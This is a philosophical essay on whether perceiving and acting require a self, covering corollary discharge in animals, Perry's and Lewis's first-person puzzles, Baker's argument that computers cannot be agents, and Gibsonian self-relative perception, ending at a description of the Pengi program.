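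Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, describe a kind of self they call the "body-self", which is a way of being organised rather than an experience or an idea. An animal has a body-self if it can move and sense, if its movements affect its senses, and if its body and sensors are arranged so that it can use those effects and act as a single unit. They argue that this comes in degrees, and that animals without nerves can have a partial body-self. A sponge, for example, has no nerves but pumps water through its body, seems to sense when a blockage weakens the flow, and then contracts to push out the waste.

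An animal can separate self-caused from outside change without a copy of its movement command. Biologists have found such copies, called corollary discharges, only in bilaterians, which are animals with a left and a right side, such as worms, insects and vertebrates. They have not found any in jellyfish, although a jellyfish can sense when it has tilted and right itself. Jékely and his colleagues say jellyfish may have corollary discharges that nobody has discovered, but they also suggest that an animal with only a few routine movements may not need a signal to indicate which one it is making. When corollary discharge did evolve, they say, it marked the difference between self and other inside the nervous system and gave animals a self "in a richer sense".

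### Does the subtraction amount to a self?

These findings could be used to defend the old argument that perceiving and reacting to the world require a self. The reasoning is that an animal that constantly mistook its own movements for outside events would recoil from its own crawling and fight its own turns. To react coherently, it must separate what it does from what happens to it, and this separation is a minimal self. Philosophers and psychologists use "minimal self" for a basic sense of being the subject of an experience. In *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020) say it includes a sense of agency, the sense of being the one who causes an action, and argue that it develops out of moving and sensing. A clinical hypothesis, which Vallortigara traces to Irwin Feinberg, is that some people with schizophrenia hear voices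 because their brains fail to mark their inner speech as their own.

If Feinberg's hypothesis is right, a healthy sense of agency depends partly on corollary discharge. But a mechanism can contribute to a sense of self in people without amounting to one in a fly. The defence also overstates what coherent reaction needs. An animal must keep self-caused changes from setting off the wrong behaviour, but it can do this in several ways. A housefly can apparently overpower its own reflex. Alonso and colleagues found that the leech's pressure neurons, unlike its light-touch neurons, did not respond to the rising rings of skin. Larvae of the marine worm *Platynereis* have some of their flow sensors at the very front of the head, where their swimming barely disturbs the water. Jékely and colleagues infer that these sensors can detect outside currents with little interference from the larva's swimming.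 The sensors' position serves the same purpose as a copy of the motor command, but the self-relation is implicit, as in Perry's chickens, because nothing inside the larva has to signal that it is swimming.

Sceptics can say that an efference copy, where there is one, is just part of a control loop. Powers (2010), in *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*, moves the start of one line in von Holst and Mittelstaedt's diagram so that the muscles receive the difference between the command and the incoming signal. The command then works like a thermostat setting, and the difference like the gap between that setting and the room temperature. Hershberger warns against treating the two schemes as the same, because an efference copy comes after a command has been issued, whereas the setting in a control loop is there beforehand. But both schemes compare two quantities, neither of which has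 to represent the animal.

A speakerphone is a closer comparison than a thermostat. Its microphone picks up the caller's voice from its own loudspeaker, and without correction the caller would hear an echo. So the phone copies the signal it sends to the loudspeaker, predicts how that signal will sound at the microphone, and subtracts the prediction. It learns the acoustics of the room and adjusts when someone moves it, much as Bell's fish learned the effect of its pulse. The phone separates the sound it causes from outside sound, but few people would say this gives it a sense of who it is.

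Some of these mechanisms, though, involve more than simple subtraction. After a fish's swimming muscles stop, it keeps gliding and water keeps flowing over its skin. In zebrafish, the corollary discharge can continue during the glide. Jékely and colleagues point out that subtracting the motor command would not be enough, because the prediction has to allow for how the body behaves in water. A circuit that does this has something in common with a self-model. If the fish could also use the same information to decide whether it could stop before a rock, we would have good reason to call the circuit a self-model.

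Bell's experiment suggests that the usual circuits fall short of that. Laboratory equipment produced the pulse that his fish learned to cancel, while the fish's own electric organ was silent. The circuit cancelled the pulse because the pulse reliably followed the command. A defender could reply, and it seems fair, that the fish did cause the pulse by an unusual route, and that this is what "self-caused" ought to mean. But then the circuit registers which changes follow from a command, and it can do so without any state that represents the creature giving the command.

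A speakerphone also subtracts its own effects from what it picks up, so it is hard to argue that the copied command is the self that computers lack. Either this subtraction is enough for a self, and the speakerphone has one, or it isn't, and the fruit fly steers well using a process that doesn't give it a self.

The body-self is harder to find in a speakerphone, which cannot move itself or explore by moving. Franklin similarly distinguishes between machines that move and those that don't. His software agent IDA never moves its one sense organ through space, so it doesn't have to tell self-caused motion from outside motion, and he takes this as a reason to deny that it is conscious. A walking robot such as Sony's dog Aibo does have to, and he thinks that one with the right corrections for its own movement might be conscious. Whether or not he is right, both the body-self and his test depend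 on having a body that moves and senses, and some computers have one.

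## First-person thought and the claim that computers cannot act

A fruit fly can tell its own turns from the turning of its surroundings without having any thought about who it is. Some philosophers have instead studied the self through what people think when they say "I". Like Oedipus and Mach, the people in their examples know some fact about themselves but don't realise it is about them. Baker's argument that computers cannot act builds on this work.

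### The editor, the shopper and the professor

In 1966, the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda published a study of the word "he". As Shigeta explains, Castañeda examined "I" indirectly, through sentences in which one person ascribes self-knowledge to another, such as "The editor of *Soul* knows that he himself is a millionaire". He argued that no name or description of the editor can replace "he himself".

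Suppose the owners of the magazine *Soul* have just appointed a millionaire as editor, but he hasn't received their letter. He knows that he himself is a millionaire, but not that the editor of *Soul* is one, because he doesn't know who got the job. Or suppose they have appointed a poor man who has just inherited a fortune, and he has heard about neither the job nor the money. If he reads about the new editor's inheritance in a newspaper and believes it, he believes that the editor of *Soul* is a millionaire, but not that he himself is. Since a person can have either belief without the other, they are different beliefs. Using the editor's name instead of his job title wouldn't make them the same, because people can forget their own names.

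Boër and Lycan (1980) tried to refute Castañeda's thesis in *Who, Me?*, but Baker and John Perry built on it, and Perry connected it to behaviour. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor to find the shopper with the leaking sack and tell him about the mess. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other. The trail got thicker with every lap, but he never caught up with anyone. Eventually he realised that the sugar was coming from his own cart, so he stopped and adjusted the sack.

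Perry had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so a different belief must have stopped him, one he would express as "I am making a mess". He tries replacing "I" with other expressions. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. A long description that fits only him explains it only if he also believed that he fit the description. Pointing doesn't help either, because with mirrors in the aisle he could have failed to recognize his own reflection, as Mach did, pointed at it, truly said "He is making a mess" and walked faster.

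Perry calls "I" an *essential indexical* in such cases. An indexical is a word like "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Some readers took him to mean that nobody could have such thoughts without indexicals. According to Anderson and Perlis's *The roots of self-awareness*, he later explained that indexicals had seemed essential only for *expressing* the thoughts. In 2022, Perry still held that there are essential indexicals in the sense he had intended.

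Perry's own solution separates what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who thinks "The department meeting is starting now" is in the same kind of state, even if they are thinking of different meetings at different times. That state leads one professor to walk down the hall to the meeting, another across campus to curse, and another on leave to smile. A professor who has believed all morning that the meeting starts at noon may still be sitting motionless in his office at noon, and he gets up only when he realises that it is now noon.

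The professor example limits what we can conclude from the shopper example. If the shopper example shows that acting on a fact requires a sense of one's own identity, the professor example should show that it also requires a sense of the present. But an alarm clock set for noon rings at noon without any thought about the present, because its ringing depends directly on the time the clock has reached.

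Most of what Perry did during the chase fitted his situation well. He kept to the trail, steered the cart round the ends of the counter and noticed the sugar getting thicker. For this he needed to know where the trail ran in relation to his cart, but not who had spilled the sugar. Anderson and Perlis call the chase a self-defeating incoherence, and a defender of the old argument could use this, because the chase itself did not fit Perry's situation and a first-person thought corrected it. But his perception was working throughout. He went wrong because he took the fact that he was spilling sugar to be a fact about some unidentified person.

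### Two gods and a man in a library

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every impersonal fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every impersonal fact about the world.

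Lewis treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so learning a proposition rules out the worlds in which it is false. The gods have already ruled out every world except their own, *w*. We can write each god's remaining possibilities as pairs of a world and an inhabitant: (*w*, the god on the tallest mountain) and (*w*, the god on the coldest mountain). Both pairs contain the same world, so no fact about that world can rule out either.

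Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. A god who believed "I live on the tallest mountain" would ascribe to himself the property of living there. The same is true of impersonal beliefs. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Lewis does not seem to reserve this account for creatures that can say "I". He credits W. V. Quine with a very similar account of desire, whose example is a cat that wants to get onto a roof to escape a dog.

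Lewis doesn't discuss what the gods' ignorance would prevent them from doing, but we can extend his story. Suppose some villagers pray for the thunderbolts to stop. The god on the coldest mountain knows that the god on the coldest mountain would have to stop throwing them, but he doesn't know that he is that god, so he cannot decide to grant the prayer. Yet he keeps throwing thunderbolts, so whatever moves his arm evidently doesn't depend on his knowing that he is the thrower.

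Lewis suggests that these gods may see every part of their world equally well, and so have no way of identifying the viewpoint they see it from, whereas an animal always sees from a particular place. He takes up another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he cannot learn from books alone who or where he is. He can also see his surroundings, though, and if he learns that Rudolf Lingens is the only person in the world in surroundings like these, he can work out both.

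Lewis points out that Lingens's perceptual belief was about his own situation from the start. Lingens uses what he sees in the library to find out who he is, so his sense of identity depends on his perception, the reverse of what the old argument claims.

### Judgements that need no identification

Lingens might still get it wrong, for instance if the biography contained an error. But if he has a headache, he can hardly be wrong about whose headache it is. Philosophers associate this observation with Sydney Shoemaker. Anderson and Perlis cite his 1968 work for the idea that self-knowledge must rest on a grasp of the self that does not require first identifying oneself.

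Suppose several skiers have fallen in a heap, and one sees blood on a sleeve and says "I am bleeding". She may be right that the arm is bleeding but wrong that it is hers, because her judgement depends on identifying the arm as her own. If she says "I am in pain" because it hurts, she hasn't noticed a pain and then worked out whose it is. She may be wrong about its cause, but she has not mistaken someone else's pain for her own.

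The way she arrived at the second judgement protects it. The word "I" can't be the reason, because it occurs in both judgements. One explanation is that her nerves carry signals from only one body, so there is nothing to identify. This is more ordinary than supposing that each of us has a special acquaintance with a self. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge can show the wrong amount of petrol, but it doesn't show the level in another car's tank by mistake, because it is connected to only one tank. The gauge makes no judgements, so the comparison explains only why no identification is needed.

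### Baker's three premises

Baker brought these ideas together in an argument that runs, in plain terms:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, a being must have a first-person perspective, which means that it can think of itself as itself, and this cannot be reduced to any other way of thinking about itself.
3. Machines have no such perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

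Baker calls the first premise a matter of definition. For the second, she draws on Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to endorse a thought of the form "I shall do A". To intend to go home, Jones must connect going home with himself, thought of in the first person, and not just with somebody who happens to be Jones. He doesn't have to put the intention into words.

Baker says that even when Jake intends that Dan should go home, Jake intends to do something himself, such as telling Dan to leave. She adds that having an intention requires further first-person beliefs. For example, Woodrow Wilson could not have intended to make the world safe for democracy if he had thought his future was fixed whatever he intended.

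Most of the paper defends the third premise, beginning with a story about a New York millionaire called J. Johnson. Kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont. He loses his memory and ends up barely earning a living on a sheep farm, where he reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire J. Johnson. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Later he wins the Vermont lottery and reads that J. Johnson's businesses have collapsed, so he comes to believe that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not.

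Baker holds that such a gap can never arise in a computer. She compares the computer to a self-defrosting refrigerator, for which defrosting itself is no different from defrosting a refrigerator that is in fact itself. For the sake of argument, she grants that computers have thoughts, in the very weak sense of internal states with propositional content. She also agrees that when a computer prints "I am in state S", the word "I" refers to that computer, much as "me" refers to the poison on a label that reads "Don't drink me". But she thinks this doesn't show that the computer has a first-person perspective, just as printing the word "pain" wouldn't show that it has feelings.

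Her main reason is that nobody could program such a perspective. Programs follow rules, either strict procedures or rules of thumb, so there would have to be rules that lead from third-person information to first-person beliefs. Baker thinks there are none. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer. People do draw such conclusions, but in so many different circumstances that Baker considers it futile to look for rules that cover them all. She argues that if people have no rules for adding to their first-person beliefs, there can be none for acquiring the ability to have such beliefs.

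She also appeals to Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that nobody can break our world down into separate facts for a program to work on. In her view, better hardware would help only if it enabled computers to get into situations like Johnson's.

Her other reason is a version of the immunity that Shoemaker described, although she doesn't name him. When Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be having a mild heart attack instead, but nobody could correct her by saying that the heartburn is Ralph's. Baker then imagines a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and another computer, R. Q tells the two apart correctly when it answers in the third person, but whenever it has to answer in the first person, it answers as if it were R. She takes this to show that computers can be wrong about whom they refer to, an error that is impossible from a first-person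 perspective.

Baker refuses to name a test that a machine could pass to prove her wrong. She says that a test like Alan Turing's shows at best that people can be fooled, and that any description of behaviour that guaranteed a first-person perspective would already have to use expressions like "he himself". She concludes that computers cannot lie, ask questions, make promises or try to avoid mistakes, because all of these require intentions.

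### Agents by definition

Baker may define an agent as a being that can form intentions, but her conclusion then applies only to such beings, not to everything that can dodge a ball. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) list a first-person perspective as only one of several proposed marks of an agent. Others include having goals, acting independently to reach them, and being able to model one's own activity. Shea's *Representation and Agency* mentions approaches on which an AI system is an agent if it represents goals and the means of achieving them. A delivery robot might be an agent by one of these definitions but not by Baker's, with no difference in what it does.

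Baker's standard for full agency does not separate dogs from computers, because neither meets it. She allows that dogs can think, and that they do things intentionally in a weaker sense. She also finds it plausible that chimpanzees that have learned to recognise themselves have a rudimentary self-consciousness. But she holds that neither dogs nor these chimpanzees can entertain propositions, so they cannot have the thoughts that "full-fledged agency" requires.

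The second premise follows almost immediately if intending is endorsing a thought of the form "I shall do A". Some philosophers reject this picture of action. Millikan (1990), for example, denies in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* that indexicals are essential to guiding action. Even on Baker's picture, the first-person perspective that intentions require cannot be very sophisticated. She wants to say that some young children have intentions although they may not yet have a concept of causing things, so by her own premise those children already have a first-person perspective.

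### Does a first-person perspective have to be inferred?

The third premise depends heavily on the claim that no rules lead to first-person beliefs. Baker is right that nothing in Oedipus's information compelled him to draw the conclusion. But a rule of thumb doesn't have to compel anyone or cover every case. Perry could have used the rule that if a trail gets thicker each time you go round and you never meet anybody, you should look in your own cart. A cleaning robot that leaks dust could follow a similar rule by comparing the trail with its record of where it has been. The rule would sometimes mislead the robot, as such rules mislead people. Baker argues that no set of rules covers *all* leaps to first-person beliefs, but this doesn't rule out rules that cover some of them.

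The cleaning robot would need a record marked as its own, and Baker could ask where the robot got it. She thinks any inference to a first-person belief needs another first-person belief as a premise. This seems right, but it applies to people as much as to computers. If so, people must have acquired their first such belief without inferring it, and Baker doesn't say how. Her reasoning rules out a computer that deduces which thing it is from impersonal facts alone, but not one whose designers have given it a first-person starting point.

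Anderson and Perlis describe how to give a computer first-person thought. They imagine a robot called JP-B4 that is leaking oil. Its program contains the rules that a robot leaking oil needs repair and that a robot needing repair must get to the repair shop. A routine then finds that robot, grabs it and tows it there. If someone enters "I am leaking oil" into JP-B4's memory, the robot searches for a robot called "I" and probably reports that it cannot find one.

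They then change the routine so that JP-B4 drives to the shop if the name is "JP-B4", and otherwise finds and tows the robot named. The entry "JP-B4 is leaking oil" now sends JP-B4 to the shop, although its memory contains no "I". The label "JP-B4" plays the same role for this robot as "I" does for an English speaker, because it is connected in the right way to the robot's actions.

The robot doesn't have to discover that it is what the label stands for. Anderson and Perlis call this "stipulation" rather than "identification". For example, a satellite receiver can store the robot's position directly under the label "JP-B4", so the robot never has to work out which object around it is at that position.

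Baker would probably say that "JP-B4" is only a name. She says the same about the "I" in the sentences of SHRDLU, an early program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In her view, we never need the words "it itself" to describe what a computer believes. To test this, suppose the repair shop sends out a list of leaking robots by serial number, and JP-B4 has no record of its own number, which is 4471. It stores "4471 is leaking oil" and sets off to find 4471. Later its camera reads the number plate on its chassis, its program links the number to the label "JP-B4", and it drives to the shop. To predict what the robot will do, we need to know whether it has registered only that 4471 is leaking or that it itself is leaking. The same distinction applies to Johnson when he read about the missing millionaire.

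A defender of Baker could reply that the robot has two labels, one better connected than the other, and doesn't *understand* that it is the one leaking. That may be true, but Baker describes her evidence as "largely linguistic", and by that sort of evidence the robot has a gap like Johnson's. To exclude the robot, she would need a further condition, such as consciousness, though she had set aside the objection that machines cannot think at all.

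Her argument about Q and R conflates two guarantees. The first is that people who use "I" in the usual way refer to themselves and take themselves to be doing so, which covers her other example, "I am six feet tall". The second is that some judgements need no identification. It covers "I have heartburn", but it need not cover "I am six feet tall", since the speaker may have mistaken someone else's pencil mark on the door frame for their own.

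Q violates the first guarantee by misusing a word. A person who had learned English badly could do the same and still have no doubt about whose heartburn he felt. Baker excludes such people by considering only the typical use of "I" by self-conscious beings, but she doesn't make a similar exception for computers. Someone could build a computer that misuses "I", but this does not show that every computer must misuse it. In one version of Anderson and Perlis's story, JP-B4 follows all the linguistic rules for "I" when it speaks and when it interprets others. As for the second guarantee, misidentification is impossible when a sensor is connected to only one machine.

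### Responsible machines

In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) ask whether an AI system could be morally responsible for what it does. They don't discuss Baker, but they reach the same obstacle. Responsible agents must respond to reasons, which Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think people can do without conscious deliberation, as when someone automatically dodges a frisbee. They see no reason in principle why AI systems couldn't respond to reasons in this sense, or represent an action's consequences and whether the action is right or wrong.

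The remaining difficulty is that a responsible agent must be aware of its actions as its own. In one example, Marta takes a test that changes the colour of her nose if she has COVID-19. The light in her room makes her think her nose looks normal, so she leaves for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If she doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller would not hold her responsible for going out infected, even though she believes what the neighbour said.

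Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller agree with Baker that acting intentionally requires awareness of oneself as the one acting, but they leave open whether a machine could have it. If first-person representation depends on conscious experience, as some philosophers hold, we cannot yet tell, because we are very far from knowing what a system needs to be conscious. Sebastián has proposed elsewhere that the basic kind of first-person representation depends on the role a state plays in keeping a system in existence. He and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why an AI system could not maintain itself this way. Farina, in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, adds that if awareness of oneself as an agent presupposes awareness of a self, the question also depends on what a self is.

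Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller deny that a name or tag attached only to one system could give it first-person awareness. If they are right, JP-B4 lacks such awareness. They illustrate their claim with Marta's case, but it doesn't show that JP-B4's label is insufficient. The neighbour's words have no effect on Marta because she hasn't connected that use of "Marta" with her own decision to go out, whereas JP-B4's label has this kind of connection.

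They also adapt Lewis's example of the gods. Two robots, C3PO and R2D2, know every impersonal fact about their surroundings, including that C3PO is naming events aloud while R2D2 is only beeping. Neither can deduce from this which robot it is, for the same reason that the gods could not. But C3PO could find out by switching off its loudspeaker and checking which sound stopped. It would need a microphone and a way to compare its commands with what it picks up, and a speakerphone already has both. The result would be about C3PO's own situation from the start, like what Lingens saw in the library. Whether C3PO would then have a first-person thought depends on what such thoughts require, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller say that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of this.

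## Perceiving in relation to oneself without representing oneself

JP-B4 drives to the repair shop because its designers gave it a label for itself. James J. Gibson, an American psychologist who studied vision, thought that animals get information about themselves just by looking around while they move. In books published in 1966 and 1979, he argued that perceiving the world always involves perceiving oneself.

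Both sides can use this idea. If seeing always includes seeing oneself, every creature with eyes has some sort of self, as the old argument requires. But the light reaching an eye may carry information about the animal without anything in the animal's brain representing that animal. In that case, a creature could perceive things in relation to itself without having any sense of its identity.

### What a moving eye picks up

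When someone walks down a corridor, the doors and light switches stream outwards in her visual field from the point she is heading for. They stream inwards when she backs away, and they stop when she stops. Gibson held that such patterns carry information about her own movement as well as about the corridor. Schwenkler's *Vision, Self-Location, and the Phenomenology of the ‘Point of View’* quotes his examples of student pilots, who see where they are going and get better at it with practice, and drivers, who see where they are going if they pay attention. An image that doesn't flow is informative too, because it normally means the eye is at rest. Gibson called this use of sight "visual kinesthesis", after the sense of one's own movement that people usually associate with muscles and joints.

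Unlike a copied motor command, this information is also available to a passenger, who sees the road stream past although she isn't driving.

Gibson also mentions people watching Cinerama, a film format with a huge curved screen, who see where they are going in the filmed scene even though they are sitting still. Flow is reliable evidence of one's own movement only if the surroundings stay still, and Gibson says it specifies movement relative to a fixed environment. Perry's chickens depend on a similar fact about where their corn is.

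### How soon the ball will arrive

The ball on the playing field shows how much a perceiver can learn from an image without representing itself. Suppose a beach ball half a metre wide is 10 metres from a woman's eye and moving straight towards it at 5 metres a second, so it will arrive in 2 seconds. Her eye receives an image that covers a certain angle and is growing, but it can't directly measure the ball's distance or speed.

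For small angles, measured in radians, the angle is the ball's width *w* divided by its distance *d*. Here that is 0.5/10 = 0.05, or about 3 degrees. If the ball approaches at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of *wv*/*d*², which is 0.5 × 5/100 = 0.025 radians a second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

(*w*/*d*) ÷ (*wv*/*d*²) = *d*/*v* = 0.05/0.025 = 2 seconds.

The width cancels out, so a ball twice as wide would give the same answer, as would one twice as far away and moving twice as fast. The woman can therefore see how soon the ball will arrive without knowing its size, distance or speed.

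Nothing in this calculation represents the woman. The result is the time until the ball reaches *her* only because the image is growing in her eye.

Suppose a man is standing 3 metres to one side of her, facing the same way. When the ball is 10 metres in front of them, he sees it 17 degrees off to the side, and a second later he sees it at 31 degrees. For her, it stays in the same direction and grows. If both follow the rule "move if something is growing fast and not drifting sideways", she will dodge and he will stay where he is. So they can react differently without either having a thought about who is in danger. The rule doesn't explain why François ducks, though, if his only information is a description of the man who is about to be shot.

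The calculation can also go wrong. A stationary balloon that is half a metre wide and widening by a quarter of a metre a second as someone blows it up will appear to be 2 seconds away. A ball aimed at the woman's knees will drift downwards in her view but still hit her, so the rule has to allow for how far her body extends below her eyes. Evolution could build in a rough allowance, but a child's would need to change as she grows. She could keep a model of her own height and update it, or she could just adjust the rule each time something hits her.

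The calculation leaves out who is moving, so it gives 2 seconds whether the ball is approaching the woman or she is running towards it. The difference hardly matters for dodging, but it does matter for staying upright.

### The moving room

When a standing person starts to tip forwards, everything in front of her expands a little in her view. If she uses this expansion to correct her balance, moving the walls should be able to make her lose it. In 1974, Lee and Aronson tried this on infants who were learning to stand. The infants stood inside a "room" of three walls and a ceiling, which could move while the floor stayed still. The researchers moved it for short periods so that an infant saw what it would normally see when swaying forwards or backwards. They chose infants partly because infants are less likely than adults to go along with what an experimenter expects.

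Lee and Aronson report in *Visual Proprioceptive Control of Standing in Human Infants* that the infants swayed and some fell over. The floor hadn't moved, so the infants had no reason to correct their posture based on signals from their feet and balance organs. The researchers conclude that seeing their own sway affects infants more strongly than information from their other senses.

An infant that falls over in this room has used false self-relative information. It reacted as if its body were moving, when it was the walls that moved. A firmer sense of its own identity would not have helped, because it wasn't mistaken about who it was.

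### Information about oneself and awareness of oneself

Some philosophers think that using such information is already a primitive form of self-consciousness. *Notes to Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* quotes Bermúdez, who argued in 1998 that if infants pick up information about themselves from the beginning of life, they are "born into the first-person perspective". This would fill a gap in Baker's account, because people would start with a first-person perspective rather than having to infer one.

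But not all of this is in place at birth. Anderson et al. (2019) describe a marked change when infants start to crawl on hands and knees. In a room whose walls can move separately, when the movement is at the edge of their view, crawlers adjust their posture more than infants who can't yet crawl. An infant could still pick up some information about itself from birth, which is enough for Bermúdez's reasoning.

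A harder case for him is the optical computer mouse. A small camera underneath takes pictures of the desk in quick succession, and the mouse calculates how far it has moved by comparing them. This is a simple form of visual kinesthesis. It is even open to a similar effect to the moving-room illusion. If you hold the mouse still and slide a sheet of paper beneath it, the pointer moves. Hardly anyone would conclude that the mouse has a first-person perspective.

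In *Ecological Perception and the Notion of a Nonconceptual Point of View*, Bermúdez argues that the information Gibson describes is not enough by itself for even a primitive form of self-awareness. A creature needs something more to have what he calls a nonconceptual point of view, a basic awareness of its bodily self that doesn't depend on having concepts. The mouse seems to support this, since it uses information about itself well but gives us no reason to think that it is aware of anything.

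So, as with the speakerphone, a defender of the old argument must accept either that the mouse has a self or that using flow to keep one's balance doesn't require one.

### A cup in front of whom?

Perry raised a puzzle about this kind of perception in his essay *Thought without Representation* (1986), which Schwenkler quotes. Perry sees a cup of coffee, reaches out and drinks from it. To do this, he must have learned how far the cup was from him and in which direction. But he isn't in his own field of vision, and nothing in his visual experience is a perception of him. How, then, can he learn from the experience where the cup is in relation to him?

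Perry's solution is that a thought can concern something even if no part of the thought stands for it. For example, someone who looks out of the window and says "It's raining" hasn't mentioned a place, but what she says is true only if it is raining where she is. Philosophers call the unmentioned place an "unarticulated constituent". In the same way, Perry's perception of the cup can concern Perry without representing him.

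Perry himself still has a part in what his perception tells him, though this is easy to miss. The philosopher Beñat Esnaola argues that some readers have made a mistake of this kind by treating "about" and "concerning" as mutually exclusive, which Perry doesn't do. On Esnaola's reading, the unarticulated constituent is part of what has to be the case for the thought to be true. If the cup is in front of somebody else, Perry's thought is false and he will miss the cup when he reaches for it.

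John Campbell makes a related point about the words we need to describe what people see. "He is sitting on my left" is relational, because it specifies whose left is meant. "It is to the left" does not specify this. Campbell calls such notions monadic, meaning that they have a place for only one thing, and he thinks that ordinary vision uses only monadic notions. A person can see that the cup is to the left without having the general idea of something being to the left of somebody.

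A guest at a dinner table can pick up the salt knowing only that it is "to the right." But to tell the woman opposite where it is, he has to know that his right is her left, which requires a notion of left and right that applies to both of them.

Other philosophers deny that vision leaves the perceiver out. Christopher Peacocke discusses a man who sees a door ahead and believes "I am in front of a door". According to Peacocke, the man's experience represents the door as standing in a certain relation *to him*, even if he can't see any part of his body. He forms his belief just by taking the experience at face value. Quassim Cassam similarly holds that when we see objects as spatially related to ourselves, we experience our own bodies as located among them.

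Schwenkler explains the disagreement with a story in which kidnappers blindfold a woman named Vashti and tie her to a chair. When they take the blindfold off, she sees red walls, a lamp, an old sofa and a lot of dust. She concludes that the room is rarely used and that she is in a red room with the lamp to her left. The first conclusion goes beyond what she sees, since she infers it from the dust. Perry and Campbell would say that the second does too, because she sees only that there are red walls around and a lamp to the left. For Peacocke and Cassam, the second conclusion may simply put what she sees into words.

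If Vashti never moved, it would be hard to tell who was right. Either description seems to fit what she sees, and she could reach for the lamp on either account.

### The rotating drum

Schwenkler's own argument uses an illusion in which people feel that they are moving. A woman sits inside a large drum with vertical stripes, similar to the cylinder around von Holst and Mittelstaedt's hoverfly. When the drum starts to turn, she briefly sees it turning, but soon it seems to stand still and she seems to be spinning the other way. Schwenkler takes this description from the psychologist Stephen Palmer, who says that many people become dizzy and nauseous. A milder version happens in railway stations, when the train on the next track pulls out and one's own train seems to move.

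The stripes drift across the woman's view in the same way before and after the illusion sets in, but her experience changes.

| Moment | Stripes in her view | How the drum looks | What seems to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drum turns | Still | Still | Nothing |
| Just after it starts | Drifting left | Turning | The drum |
| During the illusion | Drifting left | Still | She does |

With Campbell's notions, we can say that a stripe was to the right, then straight ahead, and is now to the left. This is equally true just after the drum starts and during the illusion, so it doesn't distinguish them. We can add that the drum looks as if it is turning at first and looks still during the illusion. Schwenkler thinks this leaves something out. During the illusion, the woman experiences a movement that she didn't experience before, and it can't be the drum's, because the drum now looks still.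 He concludes that her visual experience represents *her* as moving, although she can't see herself.

Schwenkler considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. The woman's illusion is more than a *belief* that she is spinning, since people can know that the drum is turning and still seem to spin. He also argues that she sees the spinning rather than feeling it in her stomach, because the illusion starts with what she sees and weakens when she attends to her other senses. He admits that whether it weakens in this way is an empirical question, and that he could be wrong about it. For a similar illusion produced by sound, he cites James Lackner, who found in 1977 that people surrounded by a rotating field of sound could seem to be rotating, though not when they could see that they weren't moving.

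Schwenkler also rejects the possibility that the woman sees *something* as moving but doesn't see it as herself. Her experience should then resemble watching another person move through a room, and it doesn't. He also rejects the idea that only her point of view seems to move. He says that perception is about things in the world and that a point of view belongs to the experience, so for her to see it move, vision would have to represent its own structure.

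He explains how she could see a body that is out of view by comparing it with seeing a cat through a picket fence. The cat looks like one whole animal, even though the slats hide much of it.

This is a strong argument against describing all of vision in terms of "left" and "right", but Campbell's side has another option. Just as "It's raining" doesn't specify a place, the brain might have a signal that means only "turning right" and doesn't specify who is turning. This signal would differ from the one for seeing another person turn, and because it depends on the woman's own eyes, it would never need to identify her. The car's fuel gauge works like this. Schwenkler could answer that a signal reserved for her own turning already represents her. But the signal represents only the turning, unlike the dot on a phone's map, which represents the phone itself.

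Even if he is right about the drum, his conclusion is only that visual experience *can* represent the perceiver's location, not that a creature must represent it to react. The infants in the moving room swayed, but they could have done so without any experience of moving. In the drum, the woman who seems to be spinning is worse off than one whose visual experience represented only the stripes.

People can also use vision to guide their movements with little conscious visual experience. *What Is It Like to Be a Robot?*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, retells a case from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's book on octopuses. Carbon monoxide damaged the brain of a woman known as DF in 1988, and afterwards she felt almost blind. She saw only vague patches of colour and had no experience of shapes. She could still post a letter through a slot set at various angles, although she couldn't describe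 the angle or indicate it by pointing. To do this, she had to turn her hand to match the slot, so her brain had the self-relative information it needed. Schwenkler's argument is about how things *look*, so it doesn't apply to the part of DF's vision that guided her hand.

### A program that plays by roles

Computer scientists have built systems that use self-relative information, and their designs show what it is useful for. One of the best known is Pengi, a program that plays a video game called Pengo. According to a description quoted by Spector in *Situated Activity*, the player uses a joystick to steer a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it and kill it if they get close enough. The penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits.

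When *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) appeared, most researchers in artificial intelligence assumed that a system acts sensibly by making a plan and carrying it out. Agre and Chapman accepted that people often make plans, but thought everyday activity consists mainly of improvising from moment to moment. Their program has no explicit model of its world, yet it does things that look planned.

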